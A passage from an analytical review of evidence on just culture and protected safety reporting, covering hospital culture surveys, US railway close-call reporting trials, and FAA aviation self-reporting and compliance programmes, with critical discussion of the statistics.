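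This is a stronger null result than Edwards's, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If patients had been split evenly between hospitals with good and poor scores, a simple comparison could reliably have detected a difference in death rates of about 1.5 percentage points. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so the true threshold was probably higher. A better culture could have saved one heart-attack patient in a hundred without the study detecting it. It might also prevent falls and medication errors while doing little for elderly heart-attack patients.

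A larger study of deaths suggests that nurses' working conditions may explain some of the positive findings. Olds and colleagues (2017) compared the views of 27,009 nurses with the outcomes of more than 850,000 patients in 600 US hospitals. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, gives the result as an odds ratio of 0.92, meaning that the odds of death were 8% lower where nurses rated the safety culture better. But Vikan and colleagues report that the culture score no longer predicted deaths once the researchers accounted for the nurses' working environment, which includes whether a ward has enough staff. Well-staffed hospitals may have both happier nurses and fewer deaths, in which case improving the culture score without hiring more staff might not reduce deaths.

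For *What Distinguishes Top-Performing Hospitals in Acute Myocardial Infarction Mortality Rates?*, Curry, Spatz and Cherlin (2011) interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals that were among the best or worst 5% for heart-attack deaths. They concluded that low death rates required a supportive organisational culture as well as good clinical practice. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by trying to change the culture, and Curry (2017) led a two-year programme to do this at ten US hospitals. It aimed to improve five aspects of culture, including psychological safety, the belief that people can speak up without being humiliated or punished. Culture improved at six of the hospitals, and heart-attack mortality fell at the same six.

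That pattern is encouraging, but it came from a before-and-after study, and the hospitals were classed as successes or failures according to what happened during the programme. The six successful hospitals may have had better managers who would have reduced deaths anyway. The programme also promoted five clinical and organisational strategies already associated with lower mortality, so even if it saved lives, psychological safety was only one of many things that changed.

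Newer research has not overcome these difficulties. *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth*, a 2026 study of six Brazilian maternity hospitals, links better culture scores to fewer adverse outcomes for newborns and for mothers and babies combined. With so few hospitals, one unusual hospital could change the result. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction, making statistical significance easier to reach.

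### Scores for blame in particular

Overall culture scores are a poor test of just culture because a hospital can raise them without punishing staff any less. Hiring more nurses, improving shift handovers and training surgical teams would probably raise most of the twelve scores. The scores for blame and punishment are more relevant. Vikan and colleagues list seven studies that found a significant link between one of these scores and at least one kind of harm.

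| Setting | How researchers measured harm | Result for the blame score |
|---|---|---|
| 91 US hospitals | 12 complications in Medicare records | Fewer complications where scores were better |
| 30 US hospitals | 13 complications in discharge records | Linked to 2 of the 13 |
| 7 hospitals in Minnesota | Infections after colon surgery | Fewer infections, but not significant after adjustment |
| 8 units in 2 Palestinian hospitals | Review of 640 patient charts | Fewer adverse events where scores were better |
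| 28 units in 20 Dutch hospitals | Reports written by staff | Fewer unintended events of some types |
| 7 hospitals in China | Nurses' estimates | Linked to 1 of 7 types of event |
| 2 hospitals in South Korea | Nurses' estimates | Linked to 1 of 5 types of event, direction unclear |

The study of 91 hospitals is the best evidence here that less fear of blame goes with less harm. It covered far more hospitals than the other six studies and did not rely on staff reports. The Palestinian study used chart review, but it covered only eight units, which is too few to separate the effect of blame from other differences between them.

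The other results are weaker. The study of 30 US hospitals covered 11 culture dimensions and 13 complications, which makes 143 possible pairs. Chance alone would produce about seven significant links among them, and the review lists five. In Minnesota, hospitals with better scores for nonpunitive response had fewer infections (correlation -0.78). But with only seven hospitals, the true correlation could have been anywhere from -0.07 to -0.97. The link was also no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how sick patients were and how many operations each hospital performed, while most of the links with teamwork and learning remained significant.

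Vikan and colleagues describe the South Korean result as a reduction in adverse events, but they give an odds ratio of 2.08, which would normally mean that the odds of an adverse event were about twice as high in the group with better scores. The researchers may have coded the variable in reverse.

Blame scores also tend to matter less when researchers account for other aspects of culture. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* reports which scores predicted the overall safety grade that staff gave their hospital. Better teamwork within units raised the odds of a better grade by 64%, and better feedback about errors raised them by 54%. Nonpunitive response to error had an odds ratio of 1.02, close to no effect. A staff grade is a weak measure of safety, and the result could mean either that less punishment helps by improving teamwork and feedback, or that teamwork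 and feedback improve safety and punishment makes little difference.

Even a strong link between blame scores and harm would not show that changing policy makes patients safer. Managers may be more relaxed about errors in hospitals where few errors have serious consequences. Good managers may treat staff fairly and also buy better equipment.

### Reporting rates and deaths in England

Hospitals across England sent incident reports to a single national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, which let researchers compare them. If more reporting leads to safer care, hospitals that report more should eventually have fewer deaths. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its ratio of actual to expected deaths.

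Reporting rates rose the longer a hospital had been connected to the database, and hospitals with higher rates scored better on independent measures of safety culture. This fits Edmondson's finding that people on hospital wards report more mistakes where they feel able to talk about them. But the more open hospitals did not have lower mortality.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) reached a similar result with a larger dataset of almost 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals over about a decade. Reporting rates were not significantly associated with mortality or patient satisfaction. Staff reported more in hospitals where they said reports were confidential and they received feedback, but those correlations were weak, at about 0.2 to 0.3.

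Reporting may still be useful despite the lack of a link with deaths. Openness and danger both raise the number of reports, so their effects on the correlation could cancel out. Staff also report many events that could never have killed anyone, and about 70% of the reports that Howell and colleagues analysed involved no harm. Preventing such events could spare patients pain and inconvenience without changing the death rate.

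Neither team tested just culture directly. A hospital can raise its reporting rate with a shorter form or a persistent safety manager, without changing its disciplinary policy.

### Chart reviews over time in the United States

Just culture spread through US hospitals after Marx's 2001 primer, so any effect on safety might appear in national records of harm. Chart reviews are the best evidence because they do not depend on staff reports. Their results vary by period, type of patient and type of harm.

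Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten hospitals in North Carolina between 2002 and 2007. They chose the state because its hospitals had been unusually active in safety work. Reviewers found 588 harms, or about 25 for every 100 admissions, and judged that 63% of them were preventable. The best estimate was that the overall rate fell by 1% a year, but the data were compatible with anything from a 6% annual fall to a 4% annual rise. A second team of reviewers, from outside the hospitals, found that preventable harms fell by about 8% a year, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

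Care appeared to become safer for some patients over the next decade. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010-2019* (Eldridge, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used records of 244,542 patients from 3,156 US hospitals. Reviewers checked each record for 21 types of adverse event, such as falls, pressure ulcers, infections and reactions to certain drugs.

| Patients | Adverse events per 1,000 discharges at the start | In 2019 | Change |
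|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | -36% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | -31% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | -39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | -36% |
| All other conditions (from 2012) | 70 | 70 | 0% |

After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the rate also fell slightly in the last group, by about 3% a year. The improvements for the other patients are large, but a fixed list of 21 events covers only part of the harm patients suffer, and hospitals had worked hard to reduce several of the listed complications.

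In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023) looked for a wider range of harm in 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, and reviewers judged about a quarter of the events preventable. The total was 978 events, or about 35 per 100 admissions, compared with 25 per 100 in North Carolina a decade earlier. The higher rate is not evidence that care had become more dangerous, because the two teams studied different states and used different methods, and the later reviewers had fuller electronic records. The Massachusetts figures cover only one year and cannot show a trend, but they do show that harm remained common long after most US hospitals had begun describing their culture as just.

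Supporters cannot credit just culture with the improvement between 2010 and 2019, because hospitals were also adopting electronic prescribing and new infection-prevention routines in those years, and from 2014 the US government cut payments to the hospitals with the highest rates of certain complications. That policy penalises hospitals for bad outcomes, roughly the reverse of what Marx recommended for individual staff, and its supporters could claim the same fall in harm. If just culture had caused a fall of a third by making staff less afraid, their fear should have fallen noticeably too, but the national score for nonpunitive response to error hardly changed over much of the same period.

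Critics would find it equally hard to use the flat results from North Carolina as evidence against just-culture reforms. Patients may have been getting older and sicker, so harm might have risen without the hospitals' safety work. Perhaps few of the ten hospitals had changed how they disciplined staff by 2007, and those that had may have improved while others got worse. None of the three chart-review teams sorted hospitals by disciplinary policy or recorded when that policy changed, so their data cannot show whether harm fell faster where managers had stopped punishing honest errors.

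## The railway trials with comparison sites

The best evidence that a just-culture programme can reduce harm comes from a US freight operation where derailments caused by human error fell by 41%, while a comparison site showed no significant change. Three other railway sites tried the same programme with less convincing results. Two had no comparison site, and at the third, derailments fell about as much in the places without the programme.

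### How the reporting system works

The railway trials tested the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, began to set up in 2003. Accidents caused by human factors had barely declined in a decade, and the regulator's database recorded what had happened but not why.

Railways were a difficult place to try such a scheme. Under a 1908 law, injured railway workers can sue their employer but receive compensation only if the railway was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, argue that this gave workers and managers a strong financial reason to blame each other. Unions, railways and the regulator took two years to negotiate a model agreement. Recruiters then approached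 seven railways, and four joined between 2007 and 2011: Union Pacific in part of Nebraska, Canadian Pacific around Chicago, New Jersey Transit, and Amtrak.

A worker who sees or causes a close call sends a report to a third party outside the railway. This was first the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA, which runs the equivalent system for aviation. An analyst interviews the worker, removes identifying details, and passes the record to a peer review team at the railway. In the early years, the bureau mailed the records to the team once a month on a secure laptop.

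The peer review team included union members, managers and an inspector from the regulator. It worked out what caused each event and recommended corrective actions to senior managers. One team had a dumpster moved because the truck that emptied it was blocking the track. Several railways redesigned the bulletins that list temporary speed limits, which crews had found hard to read. But a railway did not have to follow the team's advice and could take whatever action it considered appropriate, according to Multer, Ranney and colleagues (2013), in *Developing an effective corrective action process*.

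Confidentiality is usually enough to protect a worker when managers don't know about an event, such as a train briefly exceeding a speed limit. If managers already know, or have to be told, the worker also needs protection from discipline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS* explains that everyone who reports receives confidential treatment, but only eligible employees of participating railways receive protection, and only for certain events. Federal rules require railways to withdraw an engineer's certification to drive trains after certain violations, so the regulator waives that requirement for events the agreement covers.

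At the three sites with data, 910 of the 1,630 reports (56%) described events the railway would not otherwise have known about. In the other 720, the worker had also told the railway directly.

### How protection can prevent a derailment

A switch is a set of movable rails that directs a train onto one track or another. If a crew drives through a switch that is set for the wrong track, the wheels can force the rails apart and damage the mechanism. Railway workers call this a run-through switch. The train may continue safely, but the next one could derail.

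Crews have a reason to keep quiet about running through a switch, because it breaks the rules. Interviewees at Site 2 said that crews had sometimes tried to repair a damaged switch themselves, and that if they did it badly, the next train derailed. Under C3RS, workers who report the event and tell their managers can avoid discipline, and the managers can have the switch repaired before another train arrives.

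Repairing a reported switch removes the danger directly, whereas most just-culture programmes rely on people analysing reports and finding patterns. The peer review team at Site 2 also tried to stop crews from running through switches, but crews continued to do so, and the team was unsure whether its efforts had made any difference.

The example may not apply to hospitals. A damaged switch remains dangerous until someone repairs it, so a prompt report is valuable even if the railway learns no general lesson from it. Many medical errors leave nothing to repair.

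### Results at the four sites

The evaluators followed each site for about five years and compared the results with three to four years of earlier records. The railways asked for confidentiality, so the evaluation refers to the sites as Sites 1 to 4. Sites 1 and 4 carried freight, and Sites 2 and 3 carried passengers.

| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Change at comparison site |
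|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | -41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments caused by run-through switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | -30% | No comparison |
| 2 | Injuries to transportation staff, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | -18% | No comparison |
| 3 | All yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | -20% (not significant) | No comparison |
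| 4 | Human-factors derailments, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | -41% (not significant) | -39% |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | -32% | -40% |

A derailment is any incident in which a wheel leaves the track. Most happen in yards and do little damage. The evaluators included derailments too small for the railway to report to the regulator. This gave them larger numbers but made the count a less independent measure of harm, because a crew might be able to hide a very minor derailment. If C3RS made crews more honest, recorded derailments should have risen. This bias would make the programme look worse than it was, so it cannot explain a fall.

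### A large fall at Site 1

Workers at Site 1 sent in many reports about derailments. The railway responded by installing a camera in the yard, after a foreman had moved a switch without seeing that a train was still in the area. It also fitted reflective markers that showed which way switches were set, and introduced a policy to make sure that crews removed derails after maintenance. (A derail is a device that deliberately forces a vehicle off the track to protect people working further along.)

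Human-factors derailments fell from 4.85 per 100,000 cars moved before the first corrective actions to 2.87 afterwards. At a similar location on the same railway, which did not have C3RS, the rate went from 2.15 to 2.35. If Site 1 had followed the same trend, its rate would have risen to about 5.30. The actual rate was 46% lower:

(2.87 ÷ 4.85) ÷ (2.35 ÷ 2.15) = 0.54

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The published test statistics imply that Site 1 had about 205 derailments before the corrective actions and 137 afterwards, while the comparison site had about 160 before and 196 afterwards. With counts of this size, the true relative reduction was probably between 27% and 60%. The figures also imply that yearly traffic fell by about a sixth at both sites, so lower traffic probably does not explain the difference either.

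Regression to the mean is a more serious concern, because Site 1 began with more than twice the comparison site's derailment rate. Chance alone could explain only a small part of the fall. A count of 205 would typically vary by about 14 in either direction, and even if Site 1 had recorded 28 more derailments than its underlying risk warranted, the rate would still have fallen by about 31%. But the site might have had a temporary problem that lasted several years, such as an inexperienced workforce, and then improved without C3RS. It may also have had hazards that were unusually easy to fix. In that case the programme worked, but a railway with fewer derailments should expect a smaller benefit.

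Some of the 46% may also be due to another large safety programme at Site 1. Ranney and colleagues mention that it began at about the time when reporting to C3RS fell by 37%, in the second year, but they do not try to separate the effects of the two programmes. They had ruled out one possible comparison site because it had a safety initiative of its own, so the one they kept was probably free of such initiatives, unlike Site 1.

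Site 1's managers supplied data only on derailments that the railway had attributed to human factors, because they believed that C3RS could not affect the others. Data on the others would have helped to check whether C3RS caused the 41% fall. If derailments caused by broken equipment had fallen by as much, something besides C3RS would probably have been responsible. A rise in those derailments might have meant that managers had started to classify causes differently.

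At Site 1, incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month in the railway's own records. Interviewees credited C3RS with better tracking, so most of the rise probably came from events that crews had previously hidden. Over the same period, the average monthly cost of human-factors incidents per 100,000 cars moved fell by 53%, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the evaluators had left out a month in which a single derailment caused more than $2 million of damage.

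### Falls without a comparison at Sites 2 and 3

At Site 2, the evaluators counted only derailments caused by switches that an earlier train had run through. They compared months of high and low C3RS usage, rather than simply the years before and after the programme began. A month counted as high usage if workers sent C3RS at least one report of a run-through switch. Low usage covered nearly four years before the programme and seven scattered months during it. The rate of these derailments was 30% lower in the high-usage months.

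This definition makes it hard to tell what adopting the programme achieved. Any railway that adopts C3RS should expect some months without a useful report, and a fair test would count them as part of the programme. If the seven months had many derailments, moving them into the other group made C3RS look more effective. The definition also sorts months by what workers did in them. When someone reports a damaged switch, the railway can repair it before a train derails. A difference between the two kinds of month might therefore show that reporting helps, but not that C3RS increased reporting.

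The programme years had unusually heavy snow, which can cause derailments. The evaluators adjusted for this with a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts of events:

ln(expected derailments) = -0.248 + ln(snowfall) - 0.702 × usage + 0.004 × snowfall × usage

Usage is 1 in a high-usage month and 0 in a low-usage month. The last term was not significant, and without it, high usage multiplies expected derailments by e^-0.702, or about 0.50. The evaluators concluded that derailments would have fallen by close to 50% if the snow had been no worse than before.

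That estimate is unreliable. The evaluators assumed that twice as much snow always meant twice as many derailments, instead of estimating the effect of snow from the data. The formula also cannot be right as printed. It uses snowfall in millimetres, so it predicts about 78 derailments in a low-usage month with 100 mm of snow, when the average for such months was less than one. The evaluators presumably scaled the snowfall figures in a way they did not describe.

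The adjustment matters because the unadjusted result is weak. The monthly averages work out to only about 43 derailments in the low-usage months and 25 in the high-usage months. If the true rate had been the same throughout, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Injuries at Site 2 provide somewhat better evidence. They were 18% lower while the railway was carrying out corrective actions that could plausibly prevent injuries, and this difference was statistically significant. When this work lapsed for a little over a year, mainly because many members of the peer review team left at once, injuries returned to their old level. An effective programme should produce this pattern. However, members of the review team helped decide which corrective actions could have affected injuries, and so which months counted as active. If they knew when injuries had been low,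 that could have influenced their choices.

Yard derailments at Site 3 fell by 20%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.030 against a threshold of 0.025). The C3RS peer review team there concentrated on close calls and miscommunication in the yard rather than on derailments, and workers could not use C3RS to report minor derailments.

Neither passenger railway had a comparison site, which is a bigger problem than any of these statistical details. At Site 4, derailments fell by 40% in the parts of the region that C3RS did not cover. Site 4 was a freight operation and may have had different trends, but it shows that a fall larger than those at Sites 2 and 3 can happen without the programme.

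### Many reports and no visible benefit at Site 4

The evaluators concluded that C3RS had made no difference at Site 4. Human-factors derailments fell by 41% there, the same percentage as at Site 1, but they also fell by 39% in the rest of the region.

The evaluators could easily have missed an effect, because Site 4 had only about 16 human-factors derailments before the corrective actions and 11 afterwards. With so few, C3RS could have halved or doubled these derailments relative to the comparison area without the difference standing out from chance. The total number of derailments is larger, but human factors caused only about one in six of them, so the total would have changed little even if C3RS had worked well. The railway also did not supply the number of cars moved, so the evaluators could not adjust for changes in traffic.

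Site 4's workers filed about 3.1 reports a month per 100 eligible employees, more than three times the rate at any other site, but more reports did not necessarily mean more learning. Ranney and colleagues suggest that some reporters cared more about indemnity than about explaining what had happened. Some treated C3RS as a "get out of jail free" card and gave so little detail that the peer review team could not work out the causes. One report could protect a whole crew, so the team wanted each crew member to file one. National union officials were concerned about making this a requirement, and the parties never agreed on a change.

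The workers had some reason to be guarded. Managers introduced a harsher disciplinary system while C3RS was running, and when there were disputes over who qualified for protection, they disciplined the workers who had made the reports. The programme also lost its senior sponsor, and the local unions left the corrective actions to management. Any of these problems could have prevented a benefit, and evidence from a single site is not enough to tell which mattered most.

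The evaluators found that the three sites with better implementation also had better results. This is weaker support for the programme than it seems, because one of the eight factors in the implementation score was whether people at the site believed that C3RS was working. Good results alone were therefore likely to raise a site's score.

Although some attitudes at Site 4 got worse, workers there rated their supervisors as significantly fairer at the end of the trial than at the start, as did workers at Sites 1 and 2. So relations with supervisors improved without any visible effect on derailments.

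Workers' stated willingness to report was also a poor guide to how often they reported. At Site 1, the share willing to report to C3RS rose from about half to 83%, but the reporting rate was lower in the later years than in the early ones. At Site 4, the share fell from 82% to 62%, while the reporting rate stayed roughly constant. More than half of the unwilling workers at Site 4 said reporting was too much bother, and 29% said they feared punishment.

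The evaluators thought it reasonable to suspect that immunity would make workers more careless, and they checked for increases in derailments and injuries. Derailments did not rise at any of the four sites. This provides some reassurance, but it does not settle whether a broader amnesty would make workers more careless, because C3RS protected only people who reported, and its agreements excluded more serious incidents.

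### Measures that leniency changes by itself

Speeding was the most common subject of the cases the peer review teams analysed, and the railways took many corrective actions to reduce it. But the evaluators could not tell whether trains were speeding less often. An earlier railway study had counted how often engineers lost their certification for breaking operating rules. Ranney and colleagues rejected this measure because engineers who report a violation to C3RS can keep their certification, so the count could fall even if engineers drove exactly as before.

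The difficulty resembles the one with counting reports:

decertifications = violations × share of violations that lead to decertification

If engineers commit 100 violations a year, 20 of which lead to decertification, and the new protection halves that share, decertifications fall to 10 while violations stay at 100.

The number of discipline hearings has the same flaw as a measure of safety, but the evaluators counted the drop in hearings among the programme's benefits. Hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. Using the interviewees' own estimate of about $10,000 per hearing, the evaluators estimated that the railway had avoided 89 hearings and saved $890,000. The railway may well have saved money, but because the programme's purpose is to spare people from discipline, fewer hearings are not evidence of safer work.

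The same problem affects any evaluation that counts suspensions, dismissals or fines after a policy has made them less common. Derailments and injuries are better measures because waiving discipline does not by itself reduce their number.

### How much freedom the evaluators had

The evaluators chose different outcomes at each site, after examining the reports and corrective actions and asking staff what C3RS might have improved. This was sensible up to a point, because a programme that concentrates on switches should not fail for doing nothing about slips and falls. But the evaluators divided the data at different points too: the first corrective action at Sites 1 and 4, the start of the programme at Site 3, and changes in usage at Site 2. Their plan also allowed them to use a date after which interviewees said safety had improved. Choosing a date in this way can make random variation look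 like an effect.

The evaluation was also less independent than its authors suggest. The regulator paid for both the programme and the evaluation, and one of the five authors worked for the regulator. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, provided staff for both the team that set up C3RS and the team that evaluated it. Railway managers generally chose which employees the evaluators interviewed. The regulator later used favourable results to justify funding from Congress.

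The authors took some steps to protect their credibility. An outside statistician reviewed the calculations. They published the failure at Site 4, and they rejected decertifications as a measure even though it would probably have made the programme look better. But their executive summary reports that derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites "in the presence of" C3RS, and the accompanying chart uses only an asterisk to show that the 20% fall was not significant. A reader could easily take this for three successes, when only one of those sites had a comparison.

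All four railways volunteered, and recruiters looked for places where unions and managers already trusted each other enough to negotiate. Ranney and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to smaller railways. The same caution applies to railways with worse labour relations, where fear of punishment may be greatest and a programme like C3RS has the most to change.

### Later evaluations

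Both freight operations left C3RS after the trials, and both passenger railways stayed. Site 1 left despite its results, partly because managers and unions worried that the public could identify the railway in a shared database. The programme kept growing, mostly among passenger railways. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, listed 23 participants in August 2022.

In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) examined how much C3RS had improved safety at these railways. They held focus groups and workshops, surveyed people involved in the programme, and obtained an analysis from the regulator comparing accidents at participating and non-participating railways. They do not claim in their executive summary that accidents fell.

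Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway. Ranney and colleagues report that several fatal accidents had put pressure on passenger railways to take visible action, which helped recruit some in the Northeast. Railways that joined because of a poor safety record would distort the comparison, as hospitals with poor records may have done in Edwards's survey.

The 2024 evaluation also examined what railways did with the reports. The team sorted 232 corrective actions by the kind of barrier that each one put between a hazard and an accident:

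| Type of corrective action | Share |
|---|---|
| Administrative or organisational | 43.5% |
| Symbolic | 27.2% |
| Engineering | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | 13.8% |

More than 70% of the actions were administrative, such as new rules and procedures, or symbolic, such as signs and warnings. Both kinds usually depend on people noticing and following them, whereas a well-designed physical barrier can protect someone who is tired or distracted. Relying on such actions may limit how much harm C3RS can prevent. But a cheap sign is sometimes the right solution, and the reflective switch markers at Site 1 were themselves a visual cue.

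The railways had difficulty carrying out, documenting and tracking their corrective actions, a weakness the earlier evaluators had also found. Records from the four trial sites did not always show whether a recommended action had been taken, and contained little evidence that anyone had checked whether it worked. Tracking the effect of corrective actions is one of the programme's stated goals, and without it a railway cannot tell which of its responses prevented accidents.

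In March 2023, all the Class I freight railways, the largest in the US, committed to joining C3RS. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes how one of them tried the programme at three terminals. The evaluators aimed to help the railway improve the pilot as it ran and did not measure accidents.

The pilot repeated some of the problems at Site 4. Many workers doubted that C3RS would keep their reports confidential or protect them from discipline, and their reports often lacked the detail that the peer review teams needed. The railway had planned a pilot of only 12 months, later extended to about 18, and it had ended other safety initiatives after a year. Workers therefore had little reason to expect this one to last. The evaluators collected their data during the first nine months, so they may have recorded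 more distrust than they would have found later.

The railway's safety department was more involved than those of some other participants. Its staff coordinated the corrective actions and handled much of the administrative work for the workers on the review teams. But each terminal had its own team, and the teams rarely shared what they learned. One team found that outdated terminology was creating a safety problem and had it changed at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended changing the wording there.

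## Audits of aviation and environmental self-reporting programmes

Aviation regulators have run protected reporting on a far larger scale than any hospital or railway. Programmes in the United States, Denmark and the European Union collected many reports, but no official review, including those by government auditors, established that they made flying safer. Economists who studied a similar policy for polluters came closer to establishing an effect, because they could compare sites that disclosed violations with sites that did not.

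### A fatal accident in an airline reporting programme

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) allows US airline employees to report their own safety violations without fear of punishment. Each programme is based on an agreement between the airline, the employees' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A committee with one member from each party decides whether to accept a report and what corrective action to recommend. By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 of these agreements, most of them covering pilots, mechanics or dispatchers.

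The FAA closes the case without action if the employee's report is the only evidence of the event, and otherwise sends a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline may then require retraining, but it cannot use the report to discipline the employee. Violations that involve "intentional disregard for safety" are not eligible for these protections.

In January 2006, a contract mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running. The pilots asked within 24 hours for the accident to go into their airline's self-reporting programme, and the programme's committee accepted it. An FAA inspector who considered the pilots reckless complained, which led to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's report *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

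The auditors found that the FAA's guidance did not exclude accidents. It gave two examples of intentional disregard but did not define the term. In one, a first officer claimed to have completed an inspection but had not checked the top of the wing for ice. In the other, a mechanic knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to avoid a delay.

The committee may have been right that the pilots did not intentionally disregard safety. Accident investigators later named two organisational failures as contributing factors. The airline had not trained its contract mechanics well enough, and the airport had not publicised a ban on running engines above idle power near the terminal. But the committee accepted the report before the FAA knew the cause. The FAA's member of the committee had been a pilot at the airline, and he later passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

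The auditors wanted the programme to exclude all accidents, because federal investigators examine them anyway and a protected report would add little. The FAA disagreed, arguing that employees who trusted the programme might be more candid in a report filed within 24 hours than in an interview with an investigator. The auditors replied that aviation professionals would understand their duty to be candid. This reply is weak, since protected reporting exists because people who fear punishment do not always do their duty.

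### Was the programme an amnesty?

Some FAA, airline and union representatives treated ASAP as an amnesty and thought any consequence of a report, even extra training, was inappropriate. In the FAA's annual reviews, 50% of respondents in 2005 said people saw it this way, as did 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007. These percentages are unreliable, because the 2006 survey had only 12 participants and 16% was about two people.

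They also measure perceptions of the programme rather than how often people abused it. The auditors tried to find out how many other accidents the committees had accepted, but confidentiality rules denied them access to the airlines' records and the FAA had no national figures. The audit therefore shows confusion about the rules and one disputed case, but does not establish widespread misuse.

The confusion led pilots at Delta, American Airlines, US Airways and Comair to leave the programme over disagreements about what could happen to someone who reported. At Delta, the union objected to the airline interviewing pilots who had filed reports or sending them for check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. Delta's pilots stayed out from December 2006 until January 2009.

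Even where the programme continued, airline committee members were often reluctant to recommend corrective action when a report was the only source of information, because they feared discouraging others from reporting. They could hesitate even when the report had enough detail to act on. Protection can therefore hinder the learning it is meant to allow, as it also did at railway Site 4, where reports from people who mainly wanted indemnity contained too little detail to act on.

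### Three improvements from 310 reports

The auditors' other main criticism was that the FAA made little use of the reports. Its inspectors sent headquarters a quarterly summary for each airline, which usually gave the number of reports but not their subjects. For one airline with 310 reports in a quarter, the summary listed three safety improvements and gave no information about the remaining reports. The FAA could not have used the summaries to find out whether a hazard that looked isolated at one airline was common across the industry.

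Many of the 310 reports may have described the same few problems, and some improvements matter much more than others, so three improvements is not necessarily a poor result. The more serious finding is that the FAA could not tell whether the airlines' improvements worked. The summaries listed altitude deviations and missed checklist items quarter after quarter, with the same proposed solutions, and inspectors passed them on without further examination.

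The Inspector General took repeated reports of the same problem as a sign that an airline's programme was ineffective. That may be true, but the reports may also have continued because pilots became more willing to report a problem that was growing rarer.

The FAA accepted seven of the eight recommendations in full, including a central database for finding national trends. On the eighth, it agreed to clarify what intentional disregard means but not to exclude accidents. The auditors described ASAP as highly beneficial to airlines and did not want a return to relying mainly on fines. But they did not compare accidents or any other measure of harm at airlines with and without the programme.

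### From warning letters to counselling

In 2015, the FAA extended leniency beyond people who report their own violations. Under its Compliance Program, inspectors who find a violation can respond with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the person or company is willing and able to comply. Reckless and intentional violations still lead to legal action, so the policy excludes much the same conduct from leniency as just culture does.

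GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that seven FAA offices closed 9,079 enforcement actions in the 2012 fiscal year and 2,661 in 2019, a fall of 71%. Over the same period, compliance actions such as counselling increased in the three offices whose records the auditors examined.

Most of the fall was in warning letters and letters of correction, which dropped from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Legal actions, such as fines and suspensions, fell only slightly. The median fine stayed at roughly $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 to 90 days. The programme mainly replaced warning letters with counselling, although it is often described as a move away from penalties. Any effect on safety would have to come largely from that replacement, and the effect might be small.

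The FAA had not measured the programme's effect. Three of the eight offices responsible for enforcing safety standards had begun some kind of evaluation, two planned to do so later, and three had no plans. Of the offices with no plans, one said that nobody had told it to evaluate the programme, and another said that it already understood the benefits. When the largest office tried to work out how often violators reoffended, it found that many records contained too little information to show why the inspector had acted.

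FAA officials nevertheless believed that the programme had played a large role in the continuing fall in aviation deaths. Officials in five of seven field offices told GAO that it had improved compliance with safety standards, and eight of 13 industry associations and other organisations said it had improved compliance and transparency. But these groups are not neutral, because the field offices run the programme and many of the associations represent companies that would otherwise face more enforcement.

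Supporters and critics could each point to individual cases. One airline disclosed that it had repeatedly fitted incorrect parts to an aircraft. An FAA team traced some of the errors to an overcomplicated parts catalogue and helped the airline find a solution, and the airline has since reported fewer such errors. This shows how disclosure can lead to a fix, although the evidence of improvement again comes from the airline's own reports. At another airline, a maintenance provider failed to complete required inspections for 20 months despite inspectors' compliance actions, and the FAA never took enforcement action.

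GAO (2004) had already found that the FAA lacked the controls to measure how well its earlier enforcement policy worked. In 2020, GAO recommended that the FAA put one body in charge of the Compliance Program, collect data from all the offices, and evaluate whether the programme was meeting its goals.

GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented. The FAA had created an executive council to oversee the programme by 2021 and was collecting data centrally by 2022. In May 2025, it supplied documents showing that it had completed annual assessments for the past four years. The assessments satisfy the recommendation to evaluate the programme, but that does not mean the programme made flying safer. GAO reports no results from them. The only goal GAO describes is that people and companies correct the violations the FAA discovers, which could happen without any change in the number of accidents.

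### Denmark's law and the value of secrecy

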